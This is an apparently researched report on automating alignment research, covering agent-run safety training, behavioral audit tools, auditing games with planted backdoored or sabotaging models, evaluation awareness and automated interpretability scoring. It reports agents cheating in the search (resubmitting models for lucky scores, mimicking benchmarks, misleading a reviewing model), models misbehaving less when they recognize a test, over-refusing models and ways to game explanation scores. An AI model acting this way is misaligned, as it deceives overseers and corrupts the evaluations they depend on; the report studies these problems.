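Training can make a model safer by making it less capable, so the scoring program tested every model on three benchmarks: 300 general-knowledge questions (MMLU), 200 grade-school math problems (GSM8K) and 200 prompts with precise instructions (IFEval). A method failed if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any benchmark was entirely below the untrained model's.

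With so few questions, the intervals are wide. A score of 70% on 200 questions has an interval of about ±6.3 points, so two such intervals overlap unless the scores are almost 13 points apart. Chen and colleagues calculate that the check misses drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. They say it rules out a collapse, which is a much weaker guarantee than unchanged capability.

The winning methods did cause losses below this limit. Instruction-following fell on all ten failures, and on five of them (prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy violation and hallucination) it fell by 9.5 to 12 points. The winning method for reward hacking also lowered the model's math score by 10 points. General knowledge was flat or higher on eight of the ten. No single drop is statistically significant under the check, but the consistent fall in instruction-following is. If training had no effect on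 instruction-following and the ten results were independent, all ten would fall about one time in a thousand. Some of the runs shared the same untrained model, so the results are not fully independent, but chance remains an unlikely explanation.

Anthropic's summary nevertheless states that the agents improved the benchmarks "without degrading capabilities". The study's own figures don't support this.

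The search probably also contributes to the losses. An agent that gets credit for safety and isn't penalized for a 10-point loss of capability has no reason to avoid the loss. Subtracting capability losses from the score would remove this incentive. A larger test would also help, because with 2,000 prompts instead of 200, the same check would catch drops of about 4 points.

### Ten failures at once

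A method that fixes one failure might make another worse, and a score for a single failure wouldn't show this. The researchers therefore ran two week-long searches on much larger models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, with 12 agents each. The agents tried to improve ten kinds of behavior together. These differed somewhat from the earlier list and included self-harm and misinformation. Each model's score came from audits of 548 conversations, because running a separate benchmark for each behavior would have taken too long.

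The ordinary geometric mean would almost always be zero, because at least one of the ten behaviors can easily fail to improve. The researchers instead took the geometric mean of only the behaviors that improved and multiplied it by the share that improved. If all ten close 20% of their headroom, the score is 0.2. If one closes 80% and the rest don't improve, it is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08.

This formula is flawed because a small improvement in one behavior can lower the score. Suppose nine behaviors close half their headroom and the tenth doesn't change. The score is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If the tenth then closes 1% of its headroom, it enters the geometric mean and the score falls to about 0.34. The flaw probably had little effect on the outcome for the 32-billion-parameter model, since nine of its ten best accepted submissions improved all ten behaviors.

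The best accepted score was 21.6% for the smaller model and 38.7% for the larger. Scores in both searches leveled off before the end. The larger model's best submission came on the third day, and none of the 112 later submissions beat it. The agents could improve the ten behaviors together without significant trade-offs between them.

They did face a trade-off with helpfulness. On the smaller model, the highest-scoring submission reached 48.0%, more than double the winner's score, but the researchers rejected it because the model refused too many harmless requests. Excessive refusal was a factor in 69 of the 73 rejections. The two winners only just passed this check. Similarly, the winners in the main runs lost almost as much instruction-following ability as the capability check allowed. When agents optimize a score under a limit, the best result will often lie at the limit, so an error in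 the limit directly affects the score.

### An early version of Claude Opus 4.8

The study's most ambitious trial tested whether an AI model could align a more capable successor. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which rates slightly higher on an index of general capability. That early version had received some training on alignment-relevant data but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not new training methods. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 datasets, and the best, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap. The released Claude Opus 4.8, after its full alignment training, closed 72%.

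This is a better result on a production model than the April experiment achieved, but the score again came from a behavioral audit. In the main runs, nobody had used the audit to choose a method, so it was an independent test. Here, Sonnet 5 kept whatever raised the audit score. The 65% is also the best of more than 50 attempts. The researchers rejected datasets that made the model refuse more harmless requests or notice more often that it was under test. But they report no separate hidden test of the trained model, although the public benchmarks from the main experiment could have provided one.

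The comparison with the released model also favors Sonnet 5 because it worked only on the behaviors that the audit measures, while Anthropic's usual training has to cover many others. Chen and colleagues caution that the finding doesn't directly apply to overall alignment. In its summary, Anthropic calls the dataset "roughly 15,000 times more efficient" than its usual procedure, which would mean the usual procedure uses more than 30 million examples. This ratio compares a dataset for ten failures with one meant to shape the model's behavior in general, so it provides little evidence of how much training a laboratory could save. The researchers also didn't test whether the gains would last through further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which production models normally undergo.

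### Cheating and a narrower title

After each of the main runs, a monitor read the agents' full records, including their written reasoning, and flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In ten, an agent built training data to imitate a benchmark, and in eight, an agent tried to mislead the model that reviewed its code. Some cases fell into more than one group. Only one flagged method, a resubmission, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none was reported as a winner.

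The kind of cheating the monitor looked for therefore explains very little of the rise. However, an agent that makes a trivial change to a leading method also gets another chance at a lucky score, and the monitor would probably classify that as ordinary research. The 2.4% also includes only what the monitor caught. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the model's attempts to misbehave still tend to appear in its reasoning, but it warns that this may not hold for future models.

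The later version of the study is titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The title no longer includes "Reliably", and "well-characterized" limits the claim to failures that people already know how to measure. The abstract now describes general capability as "largely" preserved and the human submissions as "one-shot" methods. Chen and colleagues also list cases their approach can't yet handle. Some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, so agents have no score to improve. Others may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each attempted fix would take far longer than half an hour to train and test.

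## Counting evaluations generated and failures found

Chen and colleagues' agents could only work on failures that already had a benchmark. Automated researchers could also write and run new tests to look for failures nobody has recorded. This adds two quantities to plot against compute, the number of evaluations a pipeline generates and the number of failures it finds. Neither measures alignment directly, because finding a fault doesn't fix it, but both matter because developers can't deliberately fix a fault they haven't found.

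### From written questions to simulated conversations

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues had language models write questions to test other language models for traits such as sycophancy, then filter out the poor ones. This produced 154 datasets. Crowdworkers who checked samples agreed with 90 to 100% of the labels. The tests also revealed new faults, including larger models' tendency to repeat a user's views back to them.

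A written question can't show what an agent does after twenty steps of office work. Newer tools therefore simulate the whole situation. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025 and Chen and colleagues used to check their trained models, runs a behavioral audit in four steps:

1. A researcher writes a "seed", a short instruction in plain language that describes what to test.
2. An auditor model plans a scenario and plays every part except that of the model under test, called the target. It writes the target's instructions, sends messages as the user, invents tools and makes up their results.
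3. The auditor adapts to the target's replies. It can rewind the conversation to try another approach, or write the first words of the target's answer.
4. A judge model scores the transcript on several dimensions, such as deception and sycophancy, so that people can read the most worrying ones first.

The first release of Petri tested 14 models on 111 seeds, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) has 181 seeds. Two auditor models ran each of the 181 seeds once and three judges scored each transcript, which gave 362 transcripts and 1,086 scores per target. Anthropic warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models. A model's average for sycophancy depends on how many seeds could bring it out, and that number is largely arbitrary.

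Petri explores broadly, while a second tool, Bloom, measures how often one chosen behavior occurs. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages. First, an agent studies a description of the behavior and any example transcripts. Second, it invents scenarios that might bring the behavior out. Third, it runs them, playing the user and the tools. Fourth, a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behavior appears. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score 7 or more.

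Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to build tests for four behaviors in a few days and ran them on 16 models. They ran three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behavior, or 19,200 in total. Anthropic has since integrated Bloom into Petri and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* describes the combined version, in which Bloom generates the seeds and Petri runs the audits.

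### Checking the tests and the judge

Nobody knows how often a model really misbehaves, so Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on models with known faults. They wrote ten sets of instructions that each gave a model an odd habit, such as flattery or growing peppier as a conversation went on. They hid these instructions from the agent running the conversations and from the judge. Bloom's scores clearly separated the instructed model from the ordinary one for nine of the ten habits. The exception was self-promotion, and the researchers found from reading the transcripts that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the instructed one.

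The researchers scored 40 transcripts by hand to check the judge. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs, where 1 means both put the transcripts in the same order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second with 0.75. Both models had an advantage because the researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying these models' mistakes.

The model that runs the conversations, the evaluator, also affects the result. On the peppiness habit, the instructed and ordinary models differed by about 6 points with most evaluators, but by only 1 point with GPT-5. A low elicitation rate may therefore mean only that the evaluator was bad at eliciting the behavior.

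### Yield

A count of generated tests includes broken tests and near-copies. A better measure is the yield:

yield = (items generated × share valid × share distinct) / compute

An evaluation is valid if it tests what it is supposed to test, and the distinct share is the fraction of valid evaluations that remain after removing near-copies. Suppose a pipeline generates 10,000 evaluations, of which 60% are valid, and 5% of the valid ones are distinct. That leaves 10,000 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 300 valid, distinct evaluations. If the run took 1,000 GPU-hours, the yield is 0.3 per GPU-hour, whereas the raw count in the log would give 10.

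The distinct share usually falls as the pipeline runs longer and starts to repeat itself. If ten times the compute produced 100,000 items, still 60% valid but only 1% distinct, the team would have 600 useful evaluations. Output would have grown tenfold but useful output only twofold, cutting the yield from 0.3 to 0.06.

Both shares depend on judgment. Bloom lets the user set the diversity of a test set. At a setting of 0.2, a set of 50 evaluations has ten scenarios with four variations each. The variations help measure how reliably a model fails in a scenario, but they add few new situations. A team that counts them as distinct has five times the yield of a team that doesn't, so the counting rule has to stay the same along the whole curve.

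It can be just as hard to decide whether a failure is valid. Anthropic used Petri to test whether models would report an organization's wrongdoing to outsiders without being asked. Some tried to even when the supposed wrongdoing was plainly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suggests that the models were partly following a familiar kind of story. One team might record this as a failure of judgment, while another might discard the scenario as absurd.

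### Rare behavior and an imperfect judge

When a behavior is rare, a judge's false alarms can outnumber the real cases. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of 10,000 audits, and the judge catches 95% of the real cases (its sensitivity) but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It flags 95 of the 100 real cases and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only 95 of its 590 flags, about 16%, are correct.

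This can hide large changes in the model. If better training cut the misbehavior tenfold, to 0.1% of audits, the judge would still flag about 509 conversations, only 14% fewer than before.

Researchers can correct for this if they know the judge's error rates. With sensitivity s and false-positive rate f,

true rate = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

In the example, this gives (0.059 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 1%. But if the researchers thought the false-positive rate was 4%, they would get 2.1%, more than double the true value. To avoid this error, they would need many hand-labeled transcripts. With 40 harmless transcripts, an estimate of a 5% false-positive rate has a standard error of 3.4 percentage points. Reducing the standard error to half a point would take about 1,900 such transcripts.

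Checking only the flagged conversations takes less work. If a second judge with the same error rates reread the 590 flagged conversations, and its mistakes were independent of the first judge's, about 78% of the remaining flags would be correct. But two language models will probably share some mistakes, so people still need to read a sample.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) revised its cheating detector several times to reduce false positives. It then ran the detector on cases people had identified by hand, to estimate how many it missed. AISI treats its counts as lower bounds on the number of cheating attempts, which is reasonable as long as missed cases outnumber the remaining false positives.

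### How many audits it takes to see a behavior once

Suppose each audit has an independent probability p of bringing out a behavior. The probability that n audits all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To see it at least once with probability q, we need 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = q, which gives

n = ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p)

| Share of audits that bring out the behavior | Audits for an 80% chance of seeing it | Audits for a 95% chance |
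|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32 | 59 |
| 1% | 161 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,609 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 16,094 | 29,956 |

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so an 80% chance of seeing the behavior at least once requires about 1.6/p audits. A behavior ten times rarer requires ten times as many.

In *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, independent audits elicited each of four known behaviors, but the number of attempts needed varied so much that the rarest behavior accounted for most of the total compute. Adding the reviewing agent cut the compute needed for an 80% chance of eliciting this behavior by a factor of 2.2, which was roughly equivalent to making the behavior 2.2 times as common. However, the auditor had a description of each behavior, so these figures don't measure the compute needed to find a behavior that nobody has described.

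When audits find no failures, the formula gives only an upper bound on the failure rate. After 1,000 such audits, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.3%. This bound applies to the auditor's scenarios, and the rate in real use could be higher or lower.

A plot of the chance of success against the number of audits can meet the fourth condition for a useful curve, because the rate in the first few hundred audits predicts what the next few thousand will find. But the curve measures how thoroughly people have searched a model, so it would rise in the same way even if nobody fixed the model.

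### Why the number of distinct failures flattens

A model can fail in many ways, some much more common than others. If kind i appears in a share pᵢ of audits, the expected number of distinct kinds found after n audits is

D(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

Suppose there are 10 kinds of failure that each appear in 5% of audits and 100 kinds that each appear in 0.1%. The first 100 audits find about 19 kinds, the next 900 find about 54 more, and the next 9,000 find only about 37. The curve flattens although neither the model nor the pipeline has changed, because the common failures turn up early and then keep recurring.

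The kinds of failure seen only once help to estimate how much remains to be found. Let N be the total number of failures found, including repeats, and rᵢ the share of all failures that belong to kind i. The expected number of kinds seen exactly once is Σ N rᵢ(1 − rᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹. Dividing by N gives Σ rᵢ(1 − rᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹, which is almost exactly the probability that the next failure will be of a new kind. The Good–Turing estimate of this probability is therefore the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by N.

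After 1,000 audits in the example, we would expect about 600 failures, with about 37 kinds seen exactly once. The chance that the next failure is of a new kind is therefore about 37/600, or 6%. In the example, 37 undiscovered kinds make up that 6%, but thousands of much rarer kinds could add up to the same figure. The estimate gives the combined frequency of the undiscovered kinds, but not their number or how much harm they could do. It also applies only to more audits by the same pipeline. If none of the seeds involves several agents working together, the estimate can drop to zero while every multi-agent failure remains undiscovered.

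### Auditing games

Researchers need models with known faults to measure what share of failures a pipeline misses. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden fault and another team tries to find it. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* explains that people can't play the same game repeatedly, since they know the answer after the first time. An AI agent can start each game with no memory of the last one, so researchers can repeat the game and use the success rate to compare tools.

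Building the games takes a lot of work. Marks, who proposed this success rate as a measure of progress, estimated that the model for one early game took 8 to 12 months of staff time to build, and that another model of similar quality would take 1.5 to 3 months.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with hidden behaviors, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests or a habit of inventing citations. They trained each of 14 behaviors into a model in four different ways. Because many of the models readily revealed their behavior when asked, the researchers also trained them not to. An investigator agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 then examined each model and wrote ten guesses about its hidden behavior. It succeeded if any guess matched.

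With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of games. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many varied openings for the target to continue outside the usual chat format, and the target's continuations sometimes revealed what it had learned in training. When the agent had to write the openings itself, it did no better than with chat alone, and in two-thirds of those runs it never used the tool.

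More evidence didn't always lead to more correct answers. When the agent received 50 Petri transcripts selected for suspicious behavior, its success rate fell to 30.9%. It detected models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 games instead of 17, but it detected models with a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60 without Petri. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and much of their questioning was about ideas from Petri's standard seeds, such as self-preservation.

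The score doesn't penalize an agent for nine wrong guesses, so it is a poor measure of how many false alarms the agent would raise on a model with no hidden behavior. The average also depends on which behaviors the researchers chose. Fabien Roger, replying to Marks, predicted that a method's success rate on any one planted model would often be close to 0% or 100%. The animal-welfare result fits this prediction, as does the agent's single success in 16 games against one version of a model that opposes AI regulation, but the result for deference to users falls in between. If a few more of the 14 behaviors had been easy to find, the same agent would have had a much higher overall success rate.

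In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two that had no such training. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts per model from about 700 seeds, using the same settings as Anthropic's pre-release audits. A human auditor, given two hours to study the results, classified all five models correctly.

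On its own, the automated audit identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear sabotage by the other two, and the scores of individual transcripts usually reflected this. But all five models also misbehaved in minor ways, so a few serious transcripts hardly changed an average over thousands. The human succeeded by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. For catching a saboteur, one transcript in which a model states its plan is more useful than hundreds of small lapses, but in a tally of failures it counts the same as any one of them. The game was easy because the researchers had not trained these models to hide their sabotage.

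### Are planted faults like natural ones?

The way researchers plant a behavior strongly affects how easy it is to find. In AuditBench, the easiest models had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had then received the milder training against confessing. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of games against these models, but in only 22.2% against models that had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training. On these harder models, most tools worsened the agent's results, and none improved them by more than 2.1 points. A laboratory that compared tools only on the easy models could therefore pick one that does not help on the harder ones.

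Auditors can find some planted faults with a simple question. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that asking a model whether it has any surprising beliefs often exposes a false fact implanted through documents, because the documents had presented the fact as surprising. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), a study of models with planted biases, how often a model stated its bias correlated at 0.79 with how often an auditor found the bias using chat alone. In both cases, an auditor's success partly reflects how readily the model discloses the fault after training.

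Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted behaviors are easier to find than natural ones, because brief training on one behavior changes a small and recognizable part of a model's internal activity. A natural fault might be spread more widely. But natural faults could also be easier to find, because models are rarely trained specifically not to admit them. In either case, Ryan Greenblatt's objection to Marks applies, which is that test models may differ from the misaligned systems that worry Greenblatt most. A 58% success rate on AuditBench therefore does not estimate the share of real faults an audit would catch.

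### Easier tests

A pipeline may also generate tests that are easier than the ones people write. *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (Cai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares 37 physics laboratory tasks written by experts with 47 that an automated pipeline generated from published papers. An expert reviewed the generated tasks. On a scale from 0 to 4, the same nine agents averaged 1.88 on the experts' tasks and 3.07 on the generated ones. Cai and colleagues think the generated tasks were narrower and required fewer judgments that build on one another.

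The 1.19-point gap is larger than the difference between the best and worst agents in the main experiment. If a benchmark gradually replaced experts' tasks with generated ones, scores would rise without any agent improving. The same could happen with safety tests. If a pipeline generates obvious temptations, models will resist them, and a team that adds more such tests each year will see its failure rate fall. The generated tasks did preserve the ranking of the Claude-based agents, so a fixed set of them can still be useful for comparing models.

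### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. It undermines an audit if the model behaves better when it suspects a test.

A model can suspect it is being tested without changing what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's attempt to measure how often this suspicion changes the behavior of its model Claude Mythos 5.2. Investigators used interpretability tools to look for signs of test awareness inside the model, and a judge decided whether the awareness had shaped a concrete choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

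A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with a tempting way to cheat. In half of the experiment, the prompt began with a line describing the environment as part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
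| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Cheating fell by 87% from the older model to the newer one with the line, and by 40% without it. A researcher whose test was recognizable as a test would have reported more than twice the real improvement. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers one artificial environment, which the newer model may have recognized as a test even without the line.

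Anthropic tried to make audits more realistic in Petri 2.0 by rewriting the seeds and adding a classifier that makes the auditor redo any implausible step. Together, the changes produced a median drop of 47.3% in how often Claude models said they were being tested. Some models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, apparently because the opportunities now came later, among mundane material, and the models missed them. A model may therefore fail less often in a more realistic test only because it missed the opportunities.

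Dish, an add-on for Petri 3.0, runs the target with the same instructions and surrounding software as in real use. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) goes further by starting from a transcript of a real, harmless coding session. The auditor takes over partway through and continues for several turns, so it has to generate less of the scenario.

### A better pipeline or a worse model?

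When a laboratory finds more failures this year than last, either its search or its model may have changed. It can separate the two by running both pipelines on both models, with the same judge and the same number of audits. Suppose the distinct failures come out as follows:

| | Last year's model | This year's model |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's pipeline | 40 | 20 |
| This year's pipeline | 120 | 60 |

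The full table shows that the new pipeline finds three times as many failures as the old one in either model, and that each pipeline finds half as many failures in the new model as in the old one. A team that ran each pipeline only on the model from the same year would see failures rise from 40 to 60 and might conclude that the new model is worse.

Real results may not agree this closely. If last year's pipeline found only 5 failures in the new model while this year's still found 60, the new model might have learned to recognize the old tests. Gupta and colleagues warn that this problem could grow if generated evaluations end up in training data. They also found that a pipeline's settings can change which model looks worse. They ranked four Claude models by bias in their own favor, varying how much reasoning the evaluator did. The rankings agreed only weakly, with a score of 0.38 where 1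 means identical rankings. Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased at every setting, but the order of the other three changed.

As a separate check on its pipeline, a laboratory could plant hidden faults in a fixed collection of models and run every new version of the pipeline on them. If a new version finds more of the planted faults, some of the rise in natural failures found probably comes from better searching. The laboratory would have to keep the collection secret from the agents that improve the pipeline, or those agents could learn to find these particular faults.

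## Automated interpretability scores

A model that recognizes that it is being audited can behave well until the audit ends. Interpretability researchers hope to find its faults by examining its internal activity, but a large model has millions of internal parts, too many for people to study by hand. Language models can now describe these parts and grade the descriptions. The grade, called an explanation score, measures how well a description predicts when a part is active. Researchers have plotted this score against model size and against compute.

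### Features and sparse autoencoders

As a language model processes text, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, the activation vector. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition. It holds that the model gives each concept its own direction in the space of activation vectors, which lets it represent more concepts than the vectors have dimensions, as long as few concepts occur at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover these directions. It approximates an activation vector x as

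x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

where the d's are directions it has learned and the z's are their strengths, almost all of them zero for any given token. Each direction is a feature, which is active on a token when its strength is above zero. Researchers train the SAE to make the approximation close while using few features at a time. For example, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs that turn the 2,304 numbers in one layer of Gemma-2-2B into 73,728 possible features, with roughly 80 to 320 active at once.

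Ideally, each feature would match one concept the model uses, but training doesn't guarantee this. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves for a simplified model of superposition that an SAE generally fails to recover the true features unless those features are so sparse that hardly any two occur together.

### From description to score

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen et al., 2024) describes a typical pipeline, which runs ten million tokens of web text through a model and records where each feature is active. A second model, the explainer, reads short excerpts with the active tokens marked and writes a description, such as "words for positions in American football". A third model, the scorer, uses this description to predict where the feature is active in new excerpts. The four scores in use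 differ in what the scorer has to do.

| Score | Scorer's task | Number reported | Value from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict how active the feature is on each token | Correlation between predicted and real activity | 0 |
| Detection | Pick out the passages in which the feature is active | AUC | 0.5 |
| Fuzzing | Judge whether the marked tokens in a passage are ones that activate the feature | AUC | 0.5 |
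| Purity | Rate how well each passage fits the description | Average precision | About the share of passages that fit |

AUC is the probability that the scorer ranks a randomly chosen active example above an inactive one. Some studies report plain or balanced accuracy instead. Average precision is high when nearly all the passages that activate the feature most strongly fit the description.

The four scores measure different things. In an example from EleutherAI, a feature is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but it can get a high simulation score because it covers every case where the feature is active. Across 600 features, Paulo and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.70 between fuzzing and simulation scores, but only 0.44 between detection and simulation scores. A method that raises one score may therefore have little effect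 on another.

### Stronger explainers and more compute

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) introduced the method of describing a neuron and then simulating it. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. In a summary with the same title, OpenAI presents this as a step toward automating alignment research and expects the explanations to improve as models do. The average score rose with the explainer's capability, but GPT-4 still wrote worse explanations than people did. Most descriptions scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, or about 0.3%, had a description that scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons were not very interesting.

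In their course notes *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) point out that the score rose only slowly with the explainer's size and fell sharply as the explained model grew. If a laboratory always used its newest model to explain that same model, its curve could therefore fall even while its explainers improved.

Bills and colleagues also raised the score by changing what they explained. They searched one layer for directions whose activity GPT-4 could predict from a description and reached an average of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The gain came from choosing parts of the model that are easy to describe, whether or not they matter to its behavior, rather than from a better explainer. An agent told to maximize explanation scores could overoptimize them in the same way.

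In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) plotted the score against compute. For each neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, an explainer wrote k candidate descriptions, and a simulator picked the one that best predicted the neuron's activity on text the explainer had not seen. The best score followed a nearly perfect power law in k, so the researchers could predict it from compute.

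The candidates really did differ in quality, though the best of k would score higher even if they differed only by luck. For a neuron that responds to fragments such as "ab" in "stab", one candidate named the fragments and scored 0.86, while another mentioned "technical information" and scored 0.01. The automated descriptions cost about five cents per neuron and averaged 0.61, compared with 0.55 for human ones. Each automated description had scored highest of 25 candidates on a similar measure, so selection may explain part of the lead.

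Other results suggest that a stronger explainer soon stops raising scores. When Paulo and colleagues replaced Llama 3.1 70B with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the explainer, the median fuzzing score went from 0.76 to 0.75 and the median detection score from 0.74 to 0.75. Human explanations scored about the same. Replacing the scorer with an 8-billion-parameter model had a much larger effect, lowering both medians to 0.69. The researchers had tuned their prompts for Llama, which may have lowered Claude's scores. But if the scorer or the features keep the best explainers near 0.75, a flat curve doesn't show that explanations have stopped improving.

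General capability may also be the wrong quantity for the horizontal axis. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that, after fine-tuning, a model explains its own internal workings better than other models do, including more capable ones.

### How repeatable the scores are

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tests whether explanation scores are stable enough to compare across studies. It applies all four scores to up to about 250 features at a time in two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and varies four pipeline choices: the collection of text, the random draw of examples from it, the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini), and the wording of the explanation. The scorer is always Gemini Flash.

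They measured repeatability with the intraclass correlation coefficient:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance between features measures how much their scores differ from one another, and the variance within features measures how much one feature's score changes when the pipeline changes. If the standard deviation is 0.1 in both cases, the ICC is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.01) = 0.5. The researchers call an ICC below 0.5 poor and one of 0.75 or above good. An ICC of 0 means that a feature's score in one run doesn't help predict how it will compare with other features in the next. Estimates can also be slightly negative.

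| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Collection of text | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

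Each cell gives the ICC for Pythia and then for Apertus. Rewording an explanation made little difference to simulation and detection, as one would hope. But drawing different examples from the same text made every score unreliable. Reliability was poor even between two collections of general web text. A feature that responds to something specific to computer code or to Wikipedia could legitimately score differently on the two, but that can't explain the result for web text.

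The four pipeline choices together accounted for more of the variation in scores than SAE design did, on every score and both models. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance and SAE design for less than 7%. SAE design had its largest share, 11%, for detection on Apertus, where the choice of text accounted for 50%. Two groups that each test their own SAE with their own pipeline therefore can't tell from the scores which design is better.

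The top-ranked features also changed with the draw. Two random sets of 10 features out of 250 share 0.4 features on average. For simulation, detection and purity, the top ten features from different draws overlapped about that little, so a researcher who studies only the highest-scoring features is choosing them mostly at random.

This is less damaging for a scaling curve, which usually plots an average, because errors that are independent between features largely cancel out over hundreds of features. But a change in the text can shift all the scores together. The average simulation score on Pythia ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across the four collections of text, a spread more than twice the lead that Choi and colleagues' automated descriptions had over human ones. A team that switched collections halfway along its curve could mistake the resulting change in scores for progress.

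Van der Ben and colleagues tested one scorer and one layer per model, so other pipelines may be more or less stable. They also studied only reliability, meaning how well repeated measurements agree, and not whether the scores are a valid measure of an explanation's quality.

### High scores without reading the explanation

A score could be perfectly repeatable and still have little to do with the explanation. Xupeng Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, tested this on fuzzing results from Neuronpedia, a public site that stores feature descriptions and their scores. (This is not the Chen who led the study of ten alignment failures.)

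In a fuzzing run, the software marks tokens in passages that activate the feature and in passages that don't. In an active passage, it marks only tokens with at least 30% of the passage's peak activity. In each inactive passage, it marks random tokens, and the number it marks is the average number of tokens with any activity in the active passages, rounded up. Inactive passages therefore had 3.6 marks on average and active ones 1.9, although Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* page describes the proportion of marked tokens as the same in both. Within a run, every inactive passage also had the same number of marks.

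Chen's rule counts the marks in a passage and outputs "inactive" if the count equals that number, without using the description or the text. Over 1,001 runs on 500 features of GPT-2 small, the rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had scored the same runs.

The rule used the number of marks in the run's inactive passages, which the language models did not have. The software calculates this number from the feature's real activity. Chen therefore also tried a rule that uses only the marks in a run, without labels, and treats the passages with the most marks as inactive. This second rule scored 0.905. In a preregistered test on 500 new features, it scored 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the language models. A test on 27 runs from a Gemma model had too little data to show whether it did better than the language models.

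Other stored data have similar flaws. Neuronpedia cuts most of its GPT-2 passages so that the feature's peak falls on the middle token. A rule that predicts activity only on that token gets an average simulation score of 0.732. OpenAI's 2023 data files list each neuron's five most active passages first. A rule that predicts activity throughout those five and none elsewhere scored 0.227 on 400 neurons, while GPT-4's simulations, which did not have access to this order, scored 0.160.

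The language models probably weren't counting marks. When Chen rebuilt the passages so that counting marks no longer helped, the counting rule's score fell to 0.499, no better than chance, but the score of the Llama model that had graded many of the runs changed by only 0.001. The shortcut matters more if an automated researcher starts optimizing the score. An agent could raise the curve without explaining anything, either by training a scorer that learns to count marks or by writing descriptions that mention how many tokens to expect.

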